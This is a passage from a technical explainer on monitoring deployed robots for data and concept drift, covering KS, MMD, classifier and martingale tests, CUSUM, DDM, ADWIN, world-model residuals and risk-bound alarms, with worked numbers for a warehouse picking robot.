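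When nothing has changed, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) in 5% of tests, where n is the number of reference picks and m is the number of new ones. This limit is 0.045 for 10,000 reference picks and one day's 1,000 picks. If 50% of the reference picks and 56% of today's have a brightness of 120 or less, D is at least 0.06, so the test raises an alarm.

This limit assumes independent picks. If successive picks have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the day's picks give only as much information as about 540 independent ones. The limit then rises to roughly 0.061, and a gap of 0.06 no longer counts as a change.

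The KS test examines one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in how variables relate to one another. Suppose motor current normally rises with the weight of the box. If a fault breaks that link, the weights and the currents could each keep their old distribution, and two separate KS tests would miss the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many readings at once. It needs a measure of similarity between two episodes a and b, each described by a list of numbers. A common one is

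k(a, b) = exp(−(distance between a and b)² / (2h²))

which is 1 for identical episodes and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. The setting h determines how quickly it falls, and many users set it to the median distance between episodes. If x and x′ are two different reference episodes and y and y′ are two different new ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

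If nothing has changed, a new episode resembles a reference episode as much as two reference episodes resemble each other, and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference data, 0.58 within the new data and 0.55 between them. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. To check whether chance could produce 0.08, software mixes the reference and new episodes, splits them at random into two groups 1,000 times and recalculates MMD² for each split. If 0.08 is larger than 95% of those results, the test raises an alarm.

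A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The operator labels each episode "reference" or "new", trains a small neural network on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the inputs haven't changed, no network can do better on average than guessing. On 400 test episodes, half of each kind, guessing gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a score above about 54% is evidence of change at the 5% level. A score of 58% or higher would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

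The classifier can work directly on images, and the operator can look at the images it classified most confidently to see what is different. The classifier will also use trivial clues, such as a date printed in the corner of the picture. All images from one pick must stay together when the data is split, because otherwise the classifier can recognise a particular box from its training images.

### Why a daily test raises too many false alarms

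If an operator runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on a healthy robot every day, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%, in 30 days and 99% in 90 days. On average, the operator would get four or five false alarms in the 90 days between scheduled tests. Running a separate KS test on each of 50 readings would produce an average of two or three false alarms a day.

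The operator could divide the 5% by the planned number of tests. For a year of daily tests on one reading, each test would have a false alarm rate of 0.014%, and the KS limit would rise from 0.045 to 0.073. A small change could then persist for weeks without an alarm, because each test uses only one day's data.

Operators can also set the limit from experience. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) records the largest KS result in each data stream over the whole monitoring period. A robot operator could do the same for each of several healthy 90-day periods and set the limit above most of those maxima, but a new robot has no such history.

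Luo and colleagues see no obvious way to run batch tests on a continuing stream of data without losing the false alarm guarantee or needing far more data, so they developed a test that adds up evidence after every episode.

### Guess which episode is newer

Their method turns the classifier test into a series of bets:

1. The software sets aside a random sample of past episodes. It splits the others into older and more recent ones and trains a small neural network to tell which of two episodes is newer.
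2. After each new episode, it pairs that episode with a random one from the set-aside sample, and the network guesses which is newer.
3. It multiplies a score M, which starts at 1, by about 1.46 if the guess is right and by about 0.54 if it is wrong.
4. If M reaches 100, the software raises an alarm. Otherwise it adds the new episode to the recent group, trains the network a little more and waits for the next episode.

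The continued training allows the network to learn about changes that began after deployment. Each update took less than two seconds on a laptop.

The two multipliers come from the formula

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

where S is the number of right guesses in n episodes and e is about 2.718. A right guess multiplies M by 2e/(1 + e) = 1.462, and a wrong one by 2/(1 + e) = 0.538. This amounts to betting 46% of M on each guess at even odds.

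If the inputs haven't changed, the two episodes are equally likely to come in either order, and no network can predict the order better than chance. The average multiplier is then (1.462 + 0.538)/2 = 1, so the expected value of M after each update equals its current value, which makes M a martingale. M starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 100. Because M is a martingale, its expected value can't exceed 1, even if the monitor stops at the first alarm. If the probability of reaching 100 were greater than 1%, those cases alone would push the expected value above 1. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

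The multipliers also limit how fast an alarm can come. Twelve right guesses in a row raise M to only 95, so the alarm needs at least 13 episodes. If the network is right with probability a, the natural logarithm of M changes on average by

a × ln(1.462) + (1 − a) × ln(0.538) = a − 0.620

per episode. M therefore tends to grow only if more than 62% of the guesses are right. Dividing ln(100) = 4.6 by this average gives the rough delays below.

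| Right guesses | Average change in ln M per episode | Episodes until the alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | −0.12 | M tends to shrink |
| 60% | −0.02 | M tends to shrink |
| 70% | +0.08 | about 58 |
| 80% | +0.18 | about 26 |
| 90% | +0.28 | about 16 |
| 100% | +0.38 | 13 |

A network that is right 60% of the time has clearly found a difference, since 600 right guesses in 1,000 are far more than chance would produce, but M would still usually shrink. A smaller bet would fix this. With 20% of M at stake, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, and this network would need about 230 episodes to raise an alarm. The fastest possible alarm would then take 26 episodes instead of 13, but the improvement is worth that delay for a robot that makes 1,000 picks a day.

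### The taxiing and docking experiments

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. Each episode was one taxi run, represented by one image chosen at random. The network trained on 639 morning and afternoon runs, and the monitor then received evening runs in time order from 5 pm, as daylight faded. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

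They compared their method with two versions of an older one, the conformal martingale, which gives each new episode a strangeness score and bets on how that score ranks among the others. Here the score was based on the episode's distance from the nearest earlier episode. One version used the images themselves, and the other used features from a neural network.

| Method | Mean delay in episodes | Repetitions without an alarm | Average time of alarm |
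|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guessing which episode is newer | 14.45 | 0 of 100 | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal martingale on image features | 37.44 | 1 of 100 | 5:30 pm |
| Conformal martingale on images | 161.18 | 34 of 100 | 7:25 pm |

The steering software was trained only on morning images, and the aircraft consistently failed to stay on the runway after about 6:20 pm. The first two methods gave more than 45 minutes' warning on average, but the third was usually too late. A delay of 14.45 episodes is close to the minimum of 13, so the network's predictions must have been correct almost every time. It had probably learned from the morning and afternoon runs how the light changes over a day, which would have made this an easy case.

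In a second test, the researchers turned the simulated camera slightly. The alarm came after 21.8 episodes on average, with no misses in 100 repetitions. The picking robot completes that many picks in about half an hour.

In 300 runs without any change, the method raised two false alarms, after 44 and 57 episodes. That rate of 0.67% is in line with the 1% cap, but 300 runs are too few to confirm that the method stays under the cap, because the 95% confidence interval reaches 2.4%. Each run was also only 200 episodes long.

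The hardware test used a free-flyer, a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table, to imitate a spacecraft docking by camera. After 30 normal attempts, the researchers added a white strip over the docking target after each episode to simulate chipping paint. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure. Nine episodes' warning is useful, but this was one sequence on one robot, and the damage grew much faster than ordinary wear.

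The method was the fastest at detecting 13 of 15 kinds of simulated damage on one standard set of small photographs, and nine of the 15 on another. On the second set, it needed 316 images to detect JPEG compression, which was hard for the network to detect, while the conformal martingale on image features needed 36. This matters for robots because a camera update can change how the camera compresses images.

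### Changes that come after a long healthy period

Every change in Luo and colleagues' tests began with the first new episode. A real robot may work well for months before a change, and M shrinks during that time. Each healthy episode lowers ln M by 0.12 on average, so after 100 of them M is typically about 0.000006. Triggering the alarm would then take 44 right guesses in a row instead of 13. After 1,000 healthy episodes, which the picking robot completes in a single day, it would take 329.

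Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured the same kind of slowdown in a newer conformal martingale, even though it adjusts its bets as it runs. The median delay was 24 observations when the simulated data changed at the start, and 216 when the change came after 4,000 healthy observations.

A simple remedy is to start a fresh M every week. Each start adds another chance of a false alarm, so the limit has to rise. With a limit of 5,200, each start has at most a 1 in 5,200 chance of a false alarm, so the chance of one across a year's 52 starts is at most 1%. An alarm then takes at least 23 episodes from a fresh start.

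Liu and colleagues divide the starting stake among many bettors, each of whom places a first bet at a different time. Whenever the change comes, one of them has just started and has lost nothing. In a test where photographs with simulated damage followed 8,000 undamaged ones, the median detection delay was 51 photographs, compared with 245 for the earlier method. They also prove that any detector that caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm needs more evidence the longer it runs, but the extra delay need only grow with the logarithm of the time before the change.

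An operator who can accept an occasional false alarm can also use the version of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure described in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025). The procedure in effect places a new bet of 1 at every observation and raises an alarm when the total value of the bets reaches a limit c. A healthy system will eventually cause a false alarm, but on average only after at least c observations. *WATCH* sets c to 20,000, which would be 20 days of picks for the picking robot.

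### Allow for a harmless change in the mix

All these tests raise an alarm for any input change they can detect, including harmless ones. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) shows that the same input shift can barely affect one fixed model and cause serious errors in another, depending on how sharply the model's output varies in the direction of the shift.

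Prinster and colleagues use weighted conformal martingales to handle mild shifts. Their system runs two monitors, the first of which tracks only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the software estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and weights the reference examples to match. If glossy boxes have grown from 10% to 30% of the picks, each glossy example counts three times as much. The second monitor compares the model's errors on new data with its errors on the weighted reference examples, and raises no alarm if the new mix of inputs explains the errors.

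| Input monitor | Error monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild input shift that the weights can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Input shift too large to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept drift |

In tests on medical spending, bike hire and superconductors, the error monitor detected concept drift after 116 to 190 data points on average. An earlier method that tracks the model's losses directly needed 537 to 803. On small photographs, a slight change in brightness set off an ordinary conformal martingale but not the weighted one, while a severe change set off both. None of these tests involved a robot, and the error monitor needs the correct answer for each new example, which a robot may not have. A later version of the paper adds an assumption missing from one of its theorems, but the experiments and practical claims stand.

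*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extended the guessing method to robots with several monitors, without needing correct answers. On the simulated aircraft, one monitor watched the camera images and another watched the aircraft's estimated position and heading errors. Noise in the camera images set off the image monitor after 15.5 episodes and the other monitor after 26.2. A new airport set off the image monitor after 22.7 episodes and the other after 16.4. For both changes, the first alarm identified the right cause in all 100 repetitions. A third monitor, designed for changes in brightness, gave the first alarm in only 89% of the brightness tests, because these changes also affect the image monitor. On the free-flyer, the method detected camera noise after 23 steps and a new starting position after 18, compared with 32 and 58 for a conformal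 martingale.

### When the false alarm guarantee fails

The 1% cap assumes that every ordering of a healthy robot's episodes is equally likely (exchangeability). Correlated data, such as images from one episode or picks from one bin, can break this assumption.

Daily cycles are a more common problem. The taxiing test raised an alarm on an ordinary evening, which was useful because the steering software couldn't handle the dark. But a warehouse robot that works well day and night would trigger the same alarm on its first evening if its reference data came only from the daytime. Matching the reference by context helps here too. If each new episode is paired with a reference episode from the same hour, the network can't identify the new one just from the fact that recent episodes were dark. The software can instead collect a full day's episodes and test them in random order, though this can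 delay detection by up to a day. Neither method removes differences between weekdays and weekends, or between seasons.

Reusing reference data can also weaken the guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that when a conformal method ranks every new observation against the same fixed reference, the ranks depend on one another and the usual proof no longer applies. Adding new observations to the reference avoids this, but a lasting change then gradually starts to look normal. The paper's method restores the guarantee by calculating how each rank depends on the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues instead apply a small penalty to each bet to account for uncertainty in the reference. With 1,000 reference observations and 95% confidence, the average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, has to move by more than about 0.043 before the bets become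 profitable. With 10,000 observations, this threshold falls to about 0.014.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents a library with several ready-made conformal martingales, which makes these methods easier to try. An operator should still run any such monitor on healthy recordings first, because a correct formula gives no protection if the episodes are not exchangeable.

Luo and colleagues' method may have a similar weakness if it draws the same set-aside episode twice, since the earlier guess reveals something about that episode. Using each episode only once avoids the problem, but at 1,000 picks a day, a sample of 3,000 would last three days. If the operator tests one pick in 50, the sample lasts 150 days, and the tested picks are far enough apart that they rarely share a bin. With a fresh M each week, a network that is right 80% of the time would typically raise the alarm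 within about a week of the change.

### Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

No input test can detect concept drift if P(X) stays the same. Old and new inputs then follow the same distribution, so even the best possible network can tell them apart correctly only half the time, and M tends to shrink. A larger network or more data doesn't help. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, point out that many methods sold as concept drift detectors look only at the inputs and rely on data drift and concept drift happening together.

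The picking robot's worn fingers are such a case. The network might still detect a change in force readings or retry counts, but only because these describe what happened after the robot acted.

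## Track outcomes to find changes in what the correct action is

Worn gripper pads don't change the camera's images, so an operator has to detect the wear from the outcomes of the robot's actions. Even when the inputs have also changed, the size of that change is a poor guide to how much the correct action has changed. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that a severe input shift may come with only mild concept drift, or the reverse.

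A dropped box shows that the grip was wrong but not which grip would have held, while a box placed 14 mm too far to the left also shows how to correct the reach. Either failure could still be due only to a change in the mix of boxes, so the operator should count failures separately for each kind of box.

### Where robots get outcome labels

The scale on the picking robot's outgoing conveyor can label almost every pick within seconds. But a crushed box weighs the same as an intact one, so staff should also inspect a small random sample by hand. Pham and colleagues report that industry experts prefer to label such samples in batches, at a time that suits them.

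Position errors can reveal a decline before anything fails. If the robot's placements vary by 5 mm from pick to pick, the average of 1,000 placements varies by only 0.16 mm. A lasting shift of 1 mm would be noticeable within a day, even if it caused no extra failures. Where everyday tasks vary too much for this, the operator can measure accuracy at intervals. *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024) does so with a fixed set of test movements and treats the position error as a measure of wear.

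The measurement has to be independent of the part that may be faulty. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026), researchers gave the base joint of a small arm a 10-degree offset that the joint's own readings did not show. A model that used images from the wrist camera estimated the offset at 10.1 degrees. Correcting for this estimate cut the median reach error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the arm's normal variation.

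Human takeovers are another source. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as a share of time:

intervention rate = average over all episodes of (time under intervention / length of episode)

The rate at which people help the robot is best read together with its success rate. If the robot succeeds as often as before but needs more help, it is getting worse. If both rates fall, people may have stopped helping.

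A takeover is only weak evidence that the robot was wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. Takeovers also depend on the supervisor's expertise. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for clear signs such as a robot that had stopped, while experts gave the robot more time and stepped in when it was inefficient or failing. A change in who is on shift could therefore change the intervention rate even if the robot stays the same.

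Intervention records are easier to compare when fixed rules define what counts as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026) counts one when the robot exceeds a time limit for the task or when an operator aborts the run. The time limit applies in the same way whoever is on duty, but the decision to abort still depends on the operator.

### Late, missing and biased labels

Labels can arrive late, cover only some episodes or never arrive, as *STUDD* (2021) points out. If the operator learns of failures only from customer returns that take two weeks, every alarm comes at least two weeks after the failures that triggered it.

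Delay can also distort the failure rate. A customer may complain about a crushed box the next day, but the operator can count a box as a success only once the return period has passed. Software that processes labels as they arrive would at first count mostly failures. It should wait until all the picks from a given day have had the same amount of time to fail.

Labels are rarely missing at random. A box that falls off the conveyor never reaches the scale, so the picks without a label may include many of the failures. If the scale records 20 failures in a day and 10 of the 1,000 picks have no label, the failure rate could be from 2% to 3%. The number of missing labels is therefore worth monitoring too.

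Biased logging can make a decline in performance look like an improvement. Suppose the picking robot needs help 20 times a day and staff log 90% of these events, or 18. Forty days later it needs help 28 times a day, but staff have grown used to the fault. They nudge the box without stopping the robot and log only 60% of the events, or about 17. The recorded intervention rate has fallen slightly while the need for help has grown by 40%. Poor tools can add to the problem, since *Attune* (2026) notes that badly designed interfaces can overload remote operators and misdirect their attention. Someone can estimate how many events staff fail to log by comparing the log with video from a few randomly chosen hours.

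### CUSUM: a running sum of evidence

According to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), most concept drift detectors work on a simple sequence of right and wrong results. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is one of the oldest methods for such data. After each episode it adds a number that depends on how much more likely the result would be at a raised failure rate p₁ than at the original rate p₀. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes this version for monitoring patient outcomes in hospitals:

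S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + w_n)

where w_n is ln(p₁/p₀) after a failure and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a success. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h.

To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, a failure adds ln(0.03/0.02) = 0.405 and a success adds ln(0.97/0.98) = −0.0103. If the true failure rate is q, the sum changes on average by

0.405q − 0.0103(1 − q) = 0.4157q − 0.01026

per pick. At 2% it tends to fall by 1.9 a day, and the reset at zero keeps it from going negative. At 3% it rises by 2.2 a day. Without the reset, a long healthy period would build up a large negative sum that a later decline would first have to cancel.

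The alarm day for the picking robot follows in three steps, which ignore chance fluctuation:

1. The sum starts to rise when q passes 0.01026/0.4157 = 2.47%. At 0.02 percentage points a day, that takes 23.4 days.
2. After a further d days, the daily rise is 1,000 × 0.4157 × 0.0002 × d = 0.0831d. Over those d days it adds up to about 0.0416d².
3. With a limit of 13.9, d = √(13.9/0.0416) = 18.3 days.

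The alarm therefore comes near day 42, when the failure rate is about 2.8% and the robot has dropped about 175 more boxes than it would have at its original rate. The scheduled test takes 161 days on average to catch the same decline. Random variation usually makes the CUSUM alarm come several days earlier, because the reset discards runs of unusually few failures but not runs of unusually many. If staff could label only 50 random picks a day, the alarm would come near day 105.

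*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Each failure adds 1, each pick subtracts 0.0247, and the limit becomes 13.9/0.4157 = 33.4. An alarm then means that the robot has failed about 33 more times since the last reset than it would have at a 2.47% failure rate.

### How to choose the limit and the target rate

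*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^h on the average number of episodes before a false alarm on a healthy robot. For h = 13.9, the bound is about 1.09 million picks, or almost three years.

This bound is very conservative. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) shows that the chance of a false alarm within n episodes is at most e^(−h)(1 + nD). For the picking robot, D is the difference between the two success rates, 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01, so the chance of a false alarm in three years is at most about 1%. A limit of 10.5 would cap the chance at 10% a year and bring the alarm forward only to about day 39, so the higher limit adds little delay.

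The extra margin is useful because both bounds assume independent picks. With the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier for picks from the same bin, the sum's random fluctuations are about 1.4 times as large. A rough calculation then gives a few years between false alarms.

An error in the original rate can do more harm. A rate estimated from 1,000 reference picks could easily be 2% when the true rate is 2.5%. The sum would then tend to rise even if the robot hadn't changed, reaching 13.9 after about five weeks on average.

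The target rate p₁ also affects the delay. The table keeps the limit at 13.9 and again ignores chance.

| Target failure rate | Alarm in the slow decline | Delay after a jump to 3.8% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | day 37 | 3.9 days |
| 3% | day 42 | 2.5 days |
| 4% | day 58 | 2.1 days |

A target close to the original rate works well for detecting slow change because the sum starts to rise sooner. It makes the monitor slightly slower to detect a large jump, but 3.9 days is still much shorter than the scheduled test's mean delay of 212 days.

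*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou et al., 2021) explains why CUSUM is a standard choice. For a given rate of false alarms, a slightly modified version has the shortest possible worst-case average delay in detecting a change. The proof assumes independent data and a jump between two known distributions, so it does not cover a gradual decline. CUSUM still works well for gradual declines because it adds up small daily excesses that a check on each day's count would miss.

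### Page-Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

The Page-Hinkley test also adds up deviations, but usually measures them from the average so far. With x = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, it calculates

m_n = m_(n−1) + x_n − (average of x so far) − δ

and raises an alarm when m_n exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than λ. Here δ is a tolerance for small changes and λ is the alarm limit. *FLAME* (2024) notes that a larger λ gives fewer false alarms but more missed changes.

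If the operator fixes the average at 2% and sets δ = 0.0047 and λ = 33.4, the test is the same as the CUSUM above. A running average gradually rises during the decline, so the decline is measured against a higher baseline. If the average starts on the first day of the decline, the alarm comes near day 73 instead of day 42.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the failure rate p_n over all n episodes so far and its standard error, s_n = √(p_n(1 − p_n)/n). It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_n + s_n was lowest. It then applies two limits:

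- warning: p_n + s_n ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- drift alarm: p_n + s_n ≥ p_min + 3s_min

DDM needs no target rate, but *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that it can perform poorly on very slow drift. Months of good picks dilute the recent bad ones in the average. DDM also starts over after each alarm, so a false alarm during a slow decline makes the failure rate at that point its new baseline. A variant called EDDM instead tracks the distance between failures, which for the picking robot averages 50 picks at a 2% failure rate and 33 at 3%.

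ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the failure rates of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it drops the older part. For a window of n episodes,

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), with 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

Here δ limits how often ADWIN cuts the window when nothing has changed. Bayram and colleagues give the same formula but require a difference of 2ε, which makes the test slower to detect a change.

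This limit is poorly suited to rare failures because it allows for results that vary as much as coin flips. A version that uses the observed variance detects the decline much sooner, as the table shows. The table's figures are for a picking robot that works normally for 100 days before the decline begins, with ADWIN's δ set to 1% and random variation left out.

| Method | Comparison | Alarm in the slow decline |
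|---|---|---:|
| CUSUM, limit 13.9 | Fixed rate of 2% | day 42 |
| Page-Hinkley, λ = 33.4 | Average so far | day 47 |
| DDM | Lowest average so far | day 36 |
| ADWIN, limit as above | Older part of the window | day 111 |
| ADWIN, limit based on variance | Older part of the window | day 46 |

DDM's early alarm doesn't show that it is better, because the methods have different false alarm rates. Chance can easily push the error rate past DDM's limit of three standard errors when the test runs after every pick. A run of lucky picks can also set p_min too low, which makes false alarms more likely.

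ADWIN can find slow changes because its window grows while the data look stable. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that when the change is a constant b per episode, the window tends to grow to a length proportional to b^(−2/3). A decline eight times slower therefore gives a window about four times as long. But once ADWIN drops the older data, it no longer compares the robot with its original condition.

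CUSUM with a fixed baseline is the best of the four for detecting a slow decline from a well-measured starting rate. ADWIN is more useful when nobody knows the original rate or when the rate changes for harmless reasons.

### Compare predictions with what happens next

A robot can also check its predictions without labels. A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot's sensors will measure after a given action. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out that the robot observes the true next state after every action, so it can calculate the prediction error immediately. If the model predicted a firm grip but the box slips from the robot's worn fingers, the error shows that the same action now has a different effect. The correct action has probably changed too, although an unfamiliar lamp could also cause a large error without changing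 the correct action.

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, built a monitor on this idea. Their world model predicts the next 15 steps. For each sensor variable, the residual is the average gap between prediction and measurement:

residual = (1/15) × sum over i = 1 to 15 of |predicted x_(t+i) − measured x_(t+i)|

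The software averages this over all variables and calculates a second residual for the reward, a score of how well the robot does its task. It reports a change when either residual moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling average.

The monitor quickly detected damaged joints on a simulated walker and a simulated four-legged robot. It also reacted quickly when the researchers moved a policy from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale car. When they then put socks on the car's rear wheels to make them slip, the reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged sensor residual barely moved. The residual for the car's turning speed showed a clear peak, which the average had probably hidden. If one of 20 equally large residuals doubles, their average rises by only 5%, so monitoring each variable separately is better.

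All these changes were sudden. A rolling average would adapt to slow wear, for the same reason that a rolling reference does.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested slow sensor drift on four simulated walking or running robots. After 300 normal steps, a steadily growing error distorted their velocity readings for up to 700 more. Three types of detector monitored a world model's prediction errors. As the drift rate increased, the detection rate rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100%. The size of the world model made little difference, because a more accurate model made smaller errors, but the normal variation they were compared with was also smaller.

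Hong concludes that the model treats slower drift as normal variation. This may be true only for short runs, since an error too small to detect after 700 steps keeps growing on a robot that works for months.

None of the detectors picked up an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and Hong calls such drift fundamentally invisible to this kind of monitoring. But the comparison was uneven, because at the same intensity setting, the steady drift could grow to 700 times the largest value of the cyclical one. The results still suggest caution about relying on prediction errors to detect daily or seasonal changes.

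Hong also reports that CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift, probably because a world model's errors vary with the robot's movements, while CUSUM assumes a steady healthy state. CUSUM can work on prediction errors if it has a suitable description of normal errors. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies it to errors in predicting how road users will move and models normal errors as a mixture of two bell curves. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) explains that such errors tend to be low in predictable traffic and high in complex interactions. For a robot arm, an operator could reduce false alarms by comparing errors only within the same phase of the same task and giving CUSUM one value per episode.

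### A benchmark with slowly changing dynamics

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in LunarLander, a simulated landing craft. One disturbance imitated gradual mechanical wear, such as a stiffening joint. Starting at step 166 of a 500-step run, it enlarged every change in the craft's state more and more for 200 steps, then kept the enlargement constant. Each detector learned from 30 normal runs and was tested on 20 runs with the disturbance.

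The main score, AUROC, measures how well a detector ranks disturbed readings above normal readings from the same point in a run. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The two most informative results for the gradual change were these:

| Detector | AUROC | Average delay, out of 334 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| PEDM, a group of world models | 0.869 | 326 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.799 | 81 |

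PEDM ranked the readings best but usually raised its alarm almost at the end of the run or not at all. This happened because its alarm limit was the highest score in a separate set of normal data. Of the eight detectors, the one based on recent statistics, such as averages and trends, had the shortest delay. It raised its alarm when the disturbance had reached about 40% of its final strength.

Lowering PEDM's limit would shorten the delay but cause many false alarms. For the gradual change, a limit that caught 95% of the disturbed readings would also flag 48.7% of the normal ones, the lowest rate of any detector. The test is harsh because it counts readings from the first moments of the change as disturbed, even though they are almost normal.

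CUSUM did not perform best on this lasting change, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to do well on such changes. Its average AUROC over all nine disturbances was 0.495, about the same as guessing. These results can't be used to judge the failure-count CUSUM above, because theirs tracked a measure of the craft's behaviour within a single run instead of the outcomes of thousands of episodes. The whole change also took place within seconds of simulated flight in one environment, so the delays can't be converted into days for a robot that wears out over months.

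### Why outcomes alone are not enough

Outcomes may stay good until the robot suddenly fails, as with the loosening bolt described earlier. In the simulations in *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (2023), for example, a four-legged robot's performance fell by less than 2.5% when all its actuators were up to 25% weaker. When they were weaker than that, how long it could keep its balance became erratic. A monitor that tracked only the robot's performance would have given almost no warning while the actuators lost the first 25% of their strength, but a direct check of actuator strength could have measured the loss.

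In Hong's experiments, a simulated one-legged robot fell an average of 25 steps after one moderate drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. The robot was already fragile, since it fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift. Still, some faults progress too fast for even a monitor that checks every step to catch them in time.

Outcome monitoring also detects a change only after bad outcomes have occurred. The picking robot's CUSUM raises an alarm only after about 33 excess failures, which is tolerable for dropped boxes but not for collisions. An operator of automated vehicles would have to count milder events, such as hard braking or small lane departures, and rely more on direct checks of the sensors and brakes.

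## Separate harmful changes from harmless ones and limit false alarms

Input monitors also react to harmless changes such as new ceiling lamps, and a sensitive CUSUM can raise an alarm about a real rise in the failure rate that is too small to justify a technician's visit. To avoid these alarms, an operator has to decide how large a drop in performance matters and then choose a monitor that doesn't raise alarms for smaller ones.

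A harmful shift is a change that raises risk by more than a stated tolerance. Risk here means the average loss per episode, where loss is scored from 0 for a perfect episode to 1 for the worst outcome. If the operator records only success and failure, risk is the failure rate. A more detailed score might be 0.1 for a slow pick, 0.5 for a dropped box and 1 for a crushed one.

With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the picking robot could lose an extra $100 a day indefinitely without triggering an alarm, assuming the same invented cost of $10 per failed pick as before.

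### An alarm rule with two bounds

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a rule that several later methods share. After t episodes, the software raises an alarm if

L_t > U + ε

Here L_t is a lower bound on the risk since deployment, U is an upper bound on the original risk, calculated from reference data, and ε is the tolerance. For a relative tolerance, such as a 50% increase, the condition is L_t > (1 + ε)U. The rule uses bounds because chance affects both measured rates.

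The choice of formula for the bounds matters when failures are rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 reference picks failed. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3.4% at 97.5% confidence. A formula that accounts for the low variance of rare failures gives about 2.3%. With a tolerance of 1 point, the lower bound has to exceed 3.3% instead of 4.4%.

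An ordinary confidence bound is unsuitable for L_t because, like the daily tests discussed earlier, it has a new chance to be wrong at every check. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data with a known average and recalculated an ordinary 90% lower bound as the data arrived. The bound had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

A lower bound that stays valid at every check can come from the same kind of betting as the earlier martingales:

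1. Take a candidate failure rate m, such as 3%.
2. Start with a total of 1 and bet on each pick that the true rate is higher than m. After the pick, multiply the total by 1 + λ(x − m), where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is a stake chosen before the pick.
3. Rule out m if the total ever reaches 40. If the true rate is m or lower, the chance of this is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%.
4. Do the same for every other candidate rate. The lower bound is the lowest rate not yet ruled out.

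The software has at most a 2.5% chance of ever ruling out the true rate, whether it checks once a year or after every pick. There is also a 2.5% chance that U is too low, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

If the picking robot's failure rate were 5% from the first day of monitoring, the lower bound would pass 3.3% after about 940 picks, or one day, with the best possible stakes. At a failure rate of 3.8%, which is much closer to the limit, it would take about ten days. Both figures assume a constant rate. For changing rates, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another formula. It bounds the average rate since deployment but still assumes that episodes are independent.

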